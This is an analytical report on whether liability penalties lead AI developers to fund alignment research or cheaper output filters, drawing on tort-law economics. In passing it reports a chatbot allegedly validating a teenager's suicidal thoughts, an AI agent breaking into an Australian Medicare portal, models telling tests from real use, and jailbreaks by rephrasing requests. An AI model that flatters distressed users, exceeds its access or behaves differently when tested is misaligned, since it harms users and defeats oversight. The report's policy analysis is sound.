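# Do fines and damages for harmful AI outputs lead developers to invest in alignment?

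## What are these penalties, and how can a developer respond to them?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build large AI models. People use these models mostly through chatbots, which answer in text, and increasingly through agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both sometimes cause harm, and governments, courts and injured people then demand money from the developer, partly to compensate victims and partly in the hope that having to pay will make the company work harder to prevent harm.

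A developer can respond to a penalty by trying to find out why its model behaves badly and changing that. It can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter between it and the public. Either may stop the harm that led to the penalty, but they have very different effects on how the model behaves elsewhere.

An output incident is a single, identifiable event in which a model's words or actions caused harm or broke a rule, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with OpenAI's ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and described lethal methods in detail, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025).

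Developers can also be sued over false statements about a named person. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, claiming that its former chatbot, Bard, spread invented sexual assault allegations against him. A Delaware judge let the case go forward in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), but Starbuck has yet to prove his claims.

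AI agents can also cause harm without anyone reading their output. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files.

The definition is deliberately narrow because a fine or lawsuit usually has to be based on a specific event. A model that flatters its users a little too much in millions of conversations may do a lot of harm without causing any single incident that someone could take to court.

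### Who collects the money

A monetary penalty is any payment forced on a developer because of harm or a breach. Who receives it depends on the type.

A regulator's fine goes to the government. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with an AI, or to label AI-generated content, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (Chen, 2026, *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*). A civil penalty also goes to the government, but a court imposes it, usually at the request of a government lawyer. In the United States, that lawyer is often a state attorney general acting under consumer protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026.

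Damages go to the injured person. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish or deter. In March 2026, for example, a California jury held Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used their social media platforms compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages, 70% of it from Meta, according to OPB's *Jury holds Meta and Google liable* (2026). *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (Futrelle, 2026) reports a full award of $6 million, so half of it went beyond compensation. Futrelle puts Meta's 2025 profit at roughly $165 million a day, a rate at which Meta alone earns the full award in less than an hour.

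Some plaintiffs ask for far more. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company LTL LED wants over $100 million from Google because one of Google's AI tools allegedly made up a statement, after which customers cancelled contracts.

Many cases settle before a verdict, sometimes for very large sums, and the settlements often include promises about future conduct. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims from nearly every US state, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

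Legislators can also combine these types of penalty. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor for technology companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

### What a penalty attaches to

What triggers the payment probably matters more to the engineers than who receives it. The trigger can be a particular output, a failure to follow a required process, or the design of the product.

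A Munich court ruling in June 2026 ties the penalty to a particular output. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false statements or face fines of up to $285,000, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. Google plans to appeal. It could comply fully by suppressing a few sentences about the two firms. An order like this does not require Google to find out why its system invented the link, or to check whether it invents similar ones about other people.

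Australia is planning to penalise AI companies for failures of process. After the Medicare break-in, which the government did not hear about until September, ministers announced a regulator with power to penalise companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under such rules a company can owe money even if nobody was harmed, and owe nothing after a serious incident if it had complied. A government review suggested a criminal offence that would require both harmful conduct by a model and a failure by its developer to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

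Claims about design treat the chatbot as a product that left the factory with a fault. One such suit against OpenAI concerns Joshua, a user who died by suicide in August 2025. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, ChatGPT had led him to believe that certain messages would bring a human being to help him, when no human review system existed. The claims include defective design, negligent design and failure to warn. (Some of these require proof of carelessness, which is negligence, and others do not, which is strict liability.)

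A developer could not answer a claim of that sort by deleting one sentence, but the alleged defect may still be superficial. A lawyer can point to a missing warning or alarm more easily than to a flaw in how the model learned, and a company that loses a case over a missing alarm can install one and change nothing else.

### Models, filters and alignment research

Developers train a model on examples rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this method, called deep learning. The developer runs a very large number of examples through a network whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. When the network gets an example wrong, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to improve the result. A chatbot is first trained to predict what comes next in vast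 quantities of text. The developer then uses chosen answers, or ratings of answers, to push the weights towards replies it prefers. Even the people who trained the finished model still understand its inner workings poorly.

An output filter is a system separate from the main model, often a smaller model, that checks the user's message or the main model's answer and blocks or rewrites what it recognises as forbidden. It doesn't change the main model's weights, so the forbidden answers come back if the developer switches the filter off.

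Behavioural retraining changes the model's weights through further training aimed at a known kind of bad output. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) describes the usual routine, in which a "red team" writes queries meant to trigger harmful behaviour and the developer uses the findings to build safeguards, including training the model to decline politely. Users have kept finding ways round these safeguards. Attacks had become harder by the end of 2025, but people could still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

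Alignment research is work to give a model the aims and dispositions its developers intend, and to check that it has them. A disposition here means a tendency that shows across many situations, including untested ones.

The Raine case illustrates the difference. A filter might detect talk of suicide and display a helpline number. Retraining might use a few thousand sample conversations with better replies. An alignment researcher would ask why the model goes along with a distressed person. One possible explanation is that training rewarded answers users liked, and users like agreement. If so, the model should also go along with people who are paranoid or about to make a ruinous investment, and the researcher would test for that.

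Checking, which is half of the definition, is itself hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of a good disposition than it seems.

### Five responses

A developer that faces or expects a penalty can respond in five broad ways, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest.

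1. Legal defence leaves the product almost untouched. The company contests the claim, settles it, adds disclaimers or lobbies for a kinder law. Disclaimers can work. ChatGPT invented an embezzlement allegation against the radio host Mark Walters, and a Georgia court still ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Repeated warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes carried significant weight, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, although Walters had also failed to show fault or any recoverable loss.

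2. Access restriction means withdrawing a product or feature, or closing it to some users, so that the incident cannot occur. OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, with a parent's permission below 18, is a mild form. Restriction is blunt, since it also shuts out people whom the product would have helped.

3. Output filtering blocks the penalised material and leaves the model alone. A developer can add or adjust a filter fairly quickly. The typical side effect is over-blocking, the refusal of lawful and harmless material to be on the safe side. A nurse who asks about overdoses may get the same helpline number as a teenager in danger.

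4. Behavioural retraining teaches the model itself to avoid a known kind of bad output. It costs more than a filter, and the developer has to check that the model has not become worse at something else.

5. Alignment research goes after the tendency behind the output and tries to verify that it has gone. Results are slow and uncertain, and rival developers can often use them for free once someone has published them.

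This report uses the same list to sort the evidence below on online platforms, data handlers, manufacturers and AI developers. Depth means only how close a response comes to the cause of the output, not how good the response is. For example, a helpline message that appears next month may save more lives than a research programme that succeeds in five years.

The lines between these responses are also unclear. OpenAI says that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm and violent content, but an outsider cannot tell from that description whether the safeguards rely on a filter or on retraining. Some retraining may change the model's underlying disposition, and research meant for alignment also produces better filters. Developers rarely choose just one response. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes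 a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive.

Responses can also conflict. Section 230 is a US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. Peter Henderson pointed out in the 2023 Stanford HAI article that the more a developer shapes a model's speech, the weaker its claim to that protection. A company focused on its legal defence would then have a reason to do less retraining and alignment work. The argument has limits, since a Supreme Court justice had already suggested that generative AI would probably fall outside Section 230 altogether.

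### Total spending and its composition

Penalties might raise a developer's total spending on safety, and they might also raise the share of it that goes to alignment research. People who argue about penalties often treat these two effects as one.

In an invented example, a developer spends $100 million a year on safety, including $40 million on alignment research. After a costly lawsuit, it spends $200 million, including $50 million on alignment. Total spending has doubled, but alignment's share has fallen from 40% to 25%. Alignment researchers still have $10 million more, which anyone who cares only about the pace of their work would count as a gain. In a worse case, the total stays at $100 million and the developer moves researchers from alignment to filters, so alignment work shrinks. Total safety spending alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. Alignment's share matters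 because it indicates what kind of work the penalty rewards.

The hopeful hypothesis is that penalties make harmful behaviour expensive, and shallow fixes fail often enough that a company that keeps paying will eventually find it cheaper to fix the model itself. Legal duties also bind a firm when competition gives it a reason to drop voluntary promises. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case for codified duties over voluntary commitments.

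On the sceptical hypothesis, penalties fall on incidents that somebody can see and prove, so a company pays for the cheapest way to prevent those incidents, usually a disclaimer, an age limit or a filter. Money and skilled staff go to these measures, while the disposition that produced the incident stays in the model and can still produce harmful outputs where nobody can sue.

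## How is a penalty supposed to change what a company spends on safety?

Both hypotheses assume that a company weighs the cost of a safety measure against the penalties the measure would save. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) builds an economic theory of law enforcement on that assumption. Offenders, like anyone else making a choice, break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from the alternatives. Deterrence depends on the probability p that an offence leads to punishment and the size f of the punishment. For anyone indifferent to risk, only the product pf matters. A 1% chance of a $10 million fine deters such a person exactly as much as a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, because the expected penalty is $100,000 in both cases.

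It seems to follow that a government should catch very few offenders and fine them heavily, since detection is expensive and a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. Becker noted, however, that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. In the simplest case, where punishment is certain and enforcement is free, the right fine equals the harm that one more offence does to other people. A company facing that fine will still offend whenever its gain is larger than the harm, which is the right outcome under this theory.

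### Where the spending stops

Suppose a developer's model produces outputs that cause 10,000 incidents a year, each doing $200,000 of harm, for a total of $2 billion. Many victims never find out what happened, cannot prove it or don't sue, so the developer pays for one incident in ten. Its expected penalty is therefore $200 million a year, or $20,000 per incident.

Shavell (2005), in the survey *Liability for Accidents*, describes an injurer who chooses the level of spending on care, x, that minimises x plus the expected payments for harm. For this developer the sum is x + N(x)·p·h, where N(x) is the number of incidents remaining after it spends x, p is one in ten and h is $200,000. The developer keeps spending until the last dollar reduces the expected penalty by exactly one dollar.

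Imagine that four safety measures are available, and that the developer considers them in order.

| Measure | Cost | Incidents prevented | Harm prevented | Expected penalty saved | Saved if damages are ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $30m | 4,000 | $800m | $80m | $800m |
| Second | $40m | 3,000 | $600m | $60m | $600m |
| Third | $100m | 2,000 | $400m | $40m | $400m |
| Fourth | $300m | 500 | $100m | $10m | $100m |

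The developer buys the first two measures for $70 million. It refuses the third, which would spare other people $400 million of harm but save the company only $40 million, so 3,000 incidents a year continue. It would also refuse to pay $250 million for a discovery that ended all 10,000 incidents, because the discovery would save it only $200 million.

If courts instead award ten times the harm, or $2 million, in every case that reaches them, the expected penalty per incident rises to $200,000, the same as the harm, and the developer buys the third measure. It still doesn't buy the fourth, which leaves 1,000 incidents a year even under full deterrence in this sense. An economist would agree with that choice, because spending plus remaining harm comes to $370 million a year with three measures and $570 million with four.

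### Multiplying the damages

The general rule is that when a company pays for only a fraction p of the harm it does, damages should equal the harm multiplied by 1/p. If it pays for a tenth of the harm, a victim who lost $200,000 would receive that amount in compensation and another $1.8 million in punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) concluded in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts give more weight to how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. The March 2026 award against Meta and Google totaled twice the compensation, which would be about right under the 1/p rule if the companies paid half of the people they had harmed in this way.

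Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages*, however, that the rule assumes p stays the same whatever the company does. His example is a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. By changing its operations, the firm could limit the damage to $5 million, which would reduce the expected harm by $10,000. If the firm expects to pay for only one leak in four, the change saves it $2,500. Quadrupling the damages raises that saving to the full $10,000.

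But suppose the cleaner firm also looks better in court, so its chance of paying falls from 25% to 10%. Its expected liability drops from $15,000 to $5,000, which saves it exactly $10,000 without a multiplier. For reasons like this, Craswell thinks the multiplier is almost never necessary and that a much smaller penalty is often enough.

A company can also lower its chance of paying without making its product safer. If the developer in the example cut its odds from one in ten to one in twenty by hiring better lawyers or making incidents harder to trace, it would save $100 million without preventing any harm. With a multiplier of ten, it would save $1 billion, so larger penalties make evasion more profitable as well as safety.

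### Negligence and strict liability

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, where the developer pays for harm however careful it was. Under negligence, if a court counts the first two measures as reasonable care, a developer that has bought them owes nothing for the remaining 3,000 incidents, so no multiplier gives it a reason to buy the third.

If the court also expects the third measure, the damages need only be large enough to make compliance cheaper than negligence. Complying costs $170 million. Stopping at two measures costs $70 million plus $60 million in expected damages, so the developer would rather be negligent. Doubling the damages raises the cost of negligence to $190 million, so the developer would comply. Increasing them beyond that has no further effect.

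In theory, both negligence and strict liability lead to the right amount of care if the court sets the standard correctly. In practice, a court can only demand precautions it can observe. Shavell's survey gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI developer's equivalent might be how hard its researchers looked for the cause of some odd behaviour during training. That effort can reduce the damages the company pays under strict liability, but not under negligence, because the court can't observe it.

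In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025), a legal scholar who helped design a Rhode Island bill on AI liability, expects courts to apply negligence this narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver of an SUV was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques, not whether it should have built such a system at all when so little was known about making it safe. If so, negligence gives companies a reason to adopt known methods but little reason to discover new ones. Strict liability rewards anything that reduces the damages a company has to pay, though that includes filters as much as research.

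Harm depends on how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that a careful driver owes nothing under negligence and so has no reason to drive less, even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Careful taxi firms likewise charge fares that leave out the cost of the injuries their taxis still cause, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would include that cost and people would take fewer taxis.

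The same argument applies to a chatbot. A companion app might meet every reasonable standard and still cause $5 of harm per user each year, while users value it at only $3 more than it costs to run. The developer would launch it under a negligence rule, because it would owe no damages. Under strict liability it would have to charge $5 more to cover the harm, and nobody would pay that, so it wouldn't launch the app. That is the better outcome, because the app would do more harm than good.

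Victims can also be careless, and Shavell proved that no standard liability rule gets both sides' behaviour exactly right. Strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That is probably true of most incidents in which a model harms a bystander, because the bystander has often done nothing to contribute to the harm.

Courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, they generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell considers the second condition a mistake. It would be an awkward one for victims of chatbots, which are about as uncommon as taxis. (Product liability law gives some of them another route.)

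Real courts also make errors, which can raise or lower a developer's spending on safety. A developer that cannot predict how a judge will measure its care will tend to do more than the standard requires, to be safe. The need to prove causation can have the opposite effect. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%, so a company that expects always to fall below that threshold has no financial reason to reduce the risk. This could apply to the developer of a chatbot that makes self-harm slightly more likely among people who were already in danger.

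### Models of safety spending

Economists have also tried to calculate how much a company should spend to avoid an expected loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, did this for computer security. In their model a breach would cost the company L, and its probability is v if the company spends nothing more on protection, so the expected loss is vL. Every extra dollar of protection lowers the probability by less than the dollar before. For two broad families of curves with this shape, the best level of spending never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss, as *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, explains. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718.)

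Spending has a ceiling because a company needs little protection when it works very well, and protection that works badly isn't worth buying. In one of the two families, the probability of a breach after spending z is v/(αz+1)^β, where v is the probability with no spending and α and β describe how productive the spending is. At the α that justifies the most spending, the ceiling is (β/(β+1))^(β+1) times the expected loss, which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows. The ceiling doesn't hold for every curve, and some can justify spending close to the entire expected loss.

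If the invented developer's incidents followed one of these curves, it would never spend more than about $74 million to avoid its $200 million expected penalty. If it had to pay for the full $2 billion of harm, it would spend at most $736 million.

This treats the company as if it were alone, whereas many AI products pass through several companies before they reach the public. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing clients. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, each agency adds safety training of its own, and they all compete for customers. In the basic version only the agencies bear the cost of accidents,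 through fines or a damaged reputation. An agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k and n are the amounts of safety data that the agency and the provider have collected. The cost would be a with perfect training, and b is the part that training can still remove. The exponent β sets how quickly training pays off, and ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits the agency's business less well. Heavier fines raise b, and total safety investment rises with it.

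Tsoy finds that clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It ignores the rivals' loss when deciding how much to invest, but that loss reduces the industry's profit. This doesn't prove that clients invest too much in safety, because industry profit excludes any harm to the public that nobody pays for.

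The provider may invest too little in safety, because its safety training helps every client at once but it recovers the cost only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose extra training would cost $8 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies, or $10 million in total. If the provider can capture only half of that value in fees, it would earn $5 million, so it turns the training down. The agencies would willingly split the cost, but each bargains alone. Rivalry among the clients has the opposite effect, since it makes each of them willing to pay more for safety than it is worth to the group. For this reason, Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest.

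In an appendix, Tsoy shows that the effect of making the provider liable depends on whether the liability is new. If courts shift part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount, and safety investment and everyone's profits do not change. If the provider's liability is added to the clients', both have more to gain from preventing accidents, but AI also becomes less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it at all. Safety investment then rises if training can remove most of the accident costs and may fall if it cannot.

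The first result assumes that the provider and client can bargain over both the fee and the client's safety work, so it is of little help in understanding cases like Adam Raine's, in which the developer offered its chatbot directly to the public.

Two other limits of Tsoy's model are more important here. It defines safety investment as more data for known training methods, which is behavioural retraining, so it offers no evidence on whether fines would lead developers to fund research into why an AI system misbehaves. It also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows.

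Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a more pessimistic result with a simpler model. In that model, a developer brings a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either of them, with strict penalties for falling short.

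A numerical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the developer and the specialist equally split revenue of 2 for each unit of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety reaches 1.0. Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to ensure that the product reaches 0.9. The developer can then add nothing, because the specialist must make up the full 0.9. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

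Minimum standards for both companies can prevent this, and Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen ones can leave both better off. Tsoy finds no backfiring in a market with competing clients, and attributes the difference partly to the simpler cost function in the earlier model. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Laufer's model, the companies agree how to split the revenue before anyone invests, so the developer loses nothing by leaving the work to the specialist. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards, when a safer AI system commands a higher fee. Neither model is based on data about real contracts between AI companies, so it is hard to tell which is closer to the truth.

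### Do companies respond as the theory assumes?

In all these models, a fine is simply a price. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) suggests that fining people can increase the behaviour the fine is meant to deter. Six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This was probably because parents had felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, but came to see the fine as payment for a service.

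Something similar could happen at an AI company. Engineers who would have held back a risky feature because they thought releasing it was wrong might release it once the lawyers estimate that each incident will cost $20,000. But companies already put a price on most things, so there may be less guilt for a fine to displace. The experiment also did not test a fine large enough to be a serious expense.

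The theory may also understate what a company stands to lose, because bad publicity can cost more than the penalty. Suppose incidents cost the hypothetical developer $600 million a year in lost business, on top of its $200 million expected penalty. Each incident would then cost it $80,000. The third measure, which costs $100 million, would save $160 million, so the company would buy it even without a multiplier. The publicity from a lawsuit might therefore encourage more safety spending than the damages do.

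This works only if customers can tell which companies are careful. In Shavell's 1980 article, diners who know how risky each restaurant is keep restaurants careful without help from the law. If diners know only that restaurants in general sometimes poison people, a careful restaurant can't charge more for its meals, and the pressure to be careful disappears. Chatbot users are probably closer to the second group. Weil also points out that a person harmed by somebody else's AI system isn't a customer and so can't take their business elsewhere.

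In theory, a large company has as much reason as a small one to spend $30 million to save $80 million. A common objection is that penalties are too small for large companies to notice, and the invented developer's $200 million is little more than one day of Meta's 2025 profit. Managers may also pass up the saving, particularly if their bonuses depend on this year's launch and the damages arrive three years later. Similarly, Polinsky and Shavell argue that punitive damages often fall on a corporation's shareholders and customers rather than on the culpable employees.

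Profit matters more directly when the only way to prevent incidents is to withdraw the product. If the feature behind the 10,000 incidents earns $1 billion a year, no company will withdraw it to save $200 million, even though the harm is twice the profit.

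## When is a filter the cheaper way to avoid a penalty?

A developer avoids the same penalty however it prevents an incident. It therefore has a reason to buy whatever prevents the most penalties for the least money, which may not be alignment research.

Suppose the invented developer with 10,000 incidents and $200 million in expected penalties a year has only two measures to choose from. An output filter costs $10 million and stops 80% of the incidents that lead to a penalty. An alignment research programme costs $25 million and has a 30% chance of finding out why the model misbehaves. If it succeeds, the developer can change the model to prevent 60% of those incidents. These figures are also invented, and they leave out delay and discounting for now.

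Without a filter, the programme is a good investment. Its 30% chance of removing 60% of incidents cuts expected penalties by 18%, or $36 million, which is $11 million more than it costs. But the filter saves $160 million for $10 million, so the developer buys it first, leaving only $40 million in expected penalties. The programme would then save 18% of that, or $7.2 million, which is less than its $25 million cost, so the developer turns it down. Even if a successful programme ended every incident the filter missed, its expected saving would be only $12 million.

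A larger penalty can reverse this decision. If penalties were ten times as high, the developer would still face $400 million in penalties with the filter in place, and the programme would save $72 million. The developer pays for only one incident in ten, so a tenfold penalty would make it pay for all the harm it does. The programme was therefore worth its cost to society, and the developer rejected it because the penalties were too small.

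That calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on incidents that lead to a penalty and incidents that don't. But a developer has more reason to aim the filter at the 1,000 or so incidents a year that it has to pay for. If the filter stopped 800 of those and none of the others, penalties would fall by 80% but harm by only 8%. Research into the cause would then prevent an average of 1,656 of the remaining 9,200 incidents and $331 million of harm, but it would still save the developer only $7.2 million.

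### What makes a filter less attractive

Filters are likely to do worse against new kinds of harm and against agents. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Many of the steps, such as opening a page or filling in a form, would pass a filter that checked them one at a time. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions people cannot interpret.

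If the filter stopped only 30% of the penalised incidents, $140 million in penalties would remain and the programme would save $25.2 million, just enough to cover its cost. But if agents also made the research harder, so that its chance of success fell from 30% to 29%, the developer would turn it down again.

Over-blocking also costs money, because people leave a chatbot that keeps refusing reasonable requests. Suppose the filter drives away business worth $120 million a year. The developer still uses it, since it saves $160 million in penalties and costs $130 million, including the lost business. But a research success would now let the developer switch the filter off. Its total annual cost would fall from $170 million (the remaining penalties, the filter and the lost business) to $80 million in penalties. A 30% chance of saving $90 million is worth $27 million, which is more than the research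 programme costs.

When weighing a filter, a developer will usually count only the business it loses, not everything its users lose. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the public gains from powerful models in ways that earn the developer nothing, such as when a model helps people defend software against attack, so a developer that pays for all the harm may withhold too much.

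The best argument for research is probably that one discovery can prevent many kinds of incident. A developer might need separate filters for self-harm, defamation and bad financial advice. Imagine five kinds of incident, each with $200 million in expected penalties and its own 80% filter. If all five have the same cause, the research programme saves $7.2 million on each, or $36 million in total, and is worth buying even with every filter in place.

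Whether such common causes exist depends on how models work rather than on economics. A tendency to agree with users is one possible cause in the Raine case and could also explain bad investment advice, but it is harder to see how it would lead an agent to break into a website.

### Competition for the same people

The developer in the example could pay for both measures, but the people who could build a better filter may be the same people who would otherwise study the model. A penalty might then lead the company to move them off research it was already doing.

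Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employees. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and teach only the basic skills the test covers.

In the model, an employee divides effort between work that the employer can measure and work that it can't. If neither side minds risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

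α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work. (C₁₂ and C₂₂ are how much a little more measured work, and a little more unmeasured work, add to the cost of the next unit of unmeasured work.)

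If a unit of measured work is worth $10, a unit of unmeasured work is worth $8, and the employee gives up half a unit of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work, the bonus should be $6 per unit rather than $10. If the unmeasured work is worth $24 per unit, the formula gives minus $2, so the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is valuable. When doing more of one kind of work makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be more than $10.

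Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time. The owner can easily measure lateness, but not courtesy or attention to detail. A builder on a flat fee will do some careful work anyway. If the job is worthless without that care, and every hour spent on speed is taken from care, any bonus for speed makes things worse. Commercial building contracts reward timeliness more often, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality.

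A regulator that fines a developer for incidents is in a similar position to the homeowner. The regulator can count incidents, but it can't easily see whether the model has a good disposition. Some researchers may work on alignment because they think it is important, just as some teachers encourage curiosity without a bonus. A fine could pull those researchers into urgent work on filters.

The comparison with teachers holds less well in two respects. Alignment research also prevents incidents, so fines give companies some reason to fund it. And a company can hire more people more easily than a teacher can add hours to the day. I expect the problem to be worst just after a lawsuit, when the company has to respond with the staff it already has.

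Filters and alignment research can also complement each other. For example, researchers may be able to use a log of what the filter blocked to find where the model misbehaves. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one employee and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could do the same by keeping a separate alignment team whose budget doesn't depend on the number of incidents. But a fine for incidents gives the company no particular reason to do so.

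### What courts expect under negligence

Under a negligence rule, the research programme may save the developer no money. If a court regards the filter as reasonable care, the developer owes nothing for the 2,000 incidents a year that get past it, even if penalties are ten times as high.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, concludes that because courts focus on established techniques, only strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new ones. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. If every large developer uses filters, a company without one is therefore more likely to be found negligent.

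However, following industry custom does not always protect a company from liability. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) discusses *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which the owners of two tugboats argued that tugboats didn't customarily carry radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence, but radios already existed, so the owners were not expected to invent them.

Reliance on custom may even discourage companies from trying something better. The essay *Torts and Innovation* describes this reliance as a tax on innovators and a subsidy to those who copy conventional technology. A developer that replaced a standard filter with an unfamiliar change to its model could have to defend that choice in court. In *Led on the Wrong Track?*, Endres and Friehe reach a related result in a model of pollution, where companies may develop the wrong kind of technology under negligence but choose the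 kind that is best for society under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil's view of negligence is too narrow, because a court can also find a company negligent for going ahead with something it couldn't make safe. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that drug companies breach their duty of care if they sell a drug that they know, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would excuse a developer whose chatbot encouraged a child's suicide on the grounds that nobody could have predicted it, and found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that its model had passed thorough testing.

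A court could fault a company for releasing a model too early, which is a good reply to the claim that developers could escape liability by pleading ignorance. If ignorance is no excuse, a developer gains something by learning how to fix its model. But such a ruling wouldn't require the company to do research, since it could also delay the release or add another filter.

A plaintiff who did argue that the developer owed the public more research would have trouble proving causation. The programme in the example had only an 18% chance of preventing any particular incident, far below the traditional threshold of 50%. Weil makes a similar argument, and Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the negligence is clear. They may let a jury infer causation if the defendant's carelessness made a type of accident more likely and that type then happened. It is less clear that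 they would do this when the carelessness was a failure to do research that might have found nothing.

Strict liability avoids these problems because the developer pays for incidents that get past the filter, even if using that filter is standard practice. Weil lists alignment research among the precautions that strict liability should encourage, but the developer in the first example bought only the filter despite facing strict liability.

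Some forms of strict liability might make filters less attractive. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that a content filter is meant to stop harmful content, so every failure could count as a malfunction for which the developer is strictly liable, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. If the developer therefore paid for half of the incidents its filter missed, instead of a tenth, the expected penalty for those 2,000 incidents would rise from $40 million to $200 million, and the filter would save nothing. This wouldn't necessarily help alignment research, since a court could apply the same reasoning to a model that a developer had trained not to cause harm.

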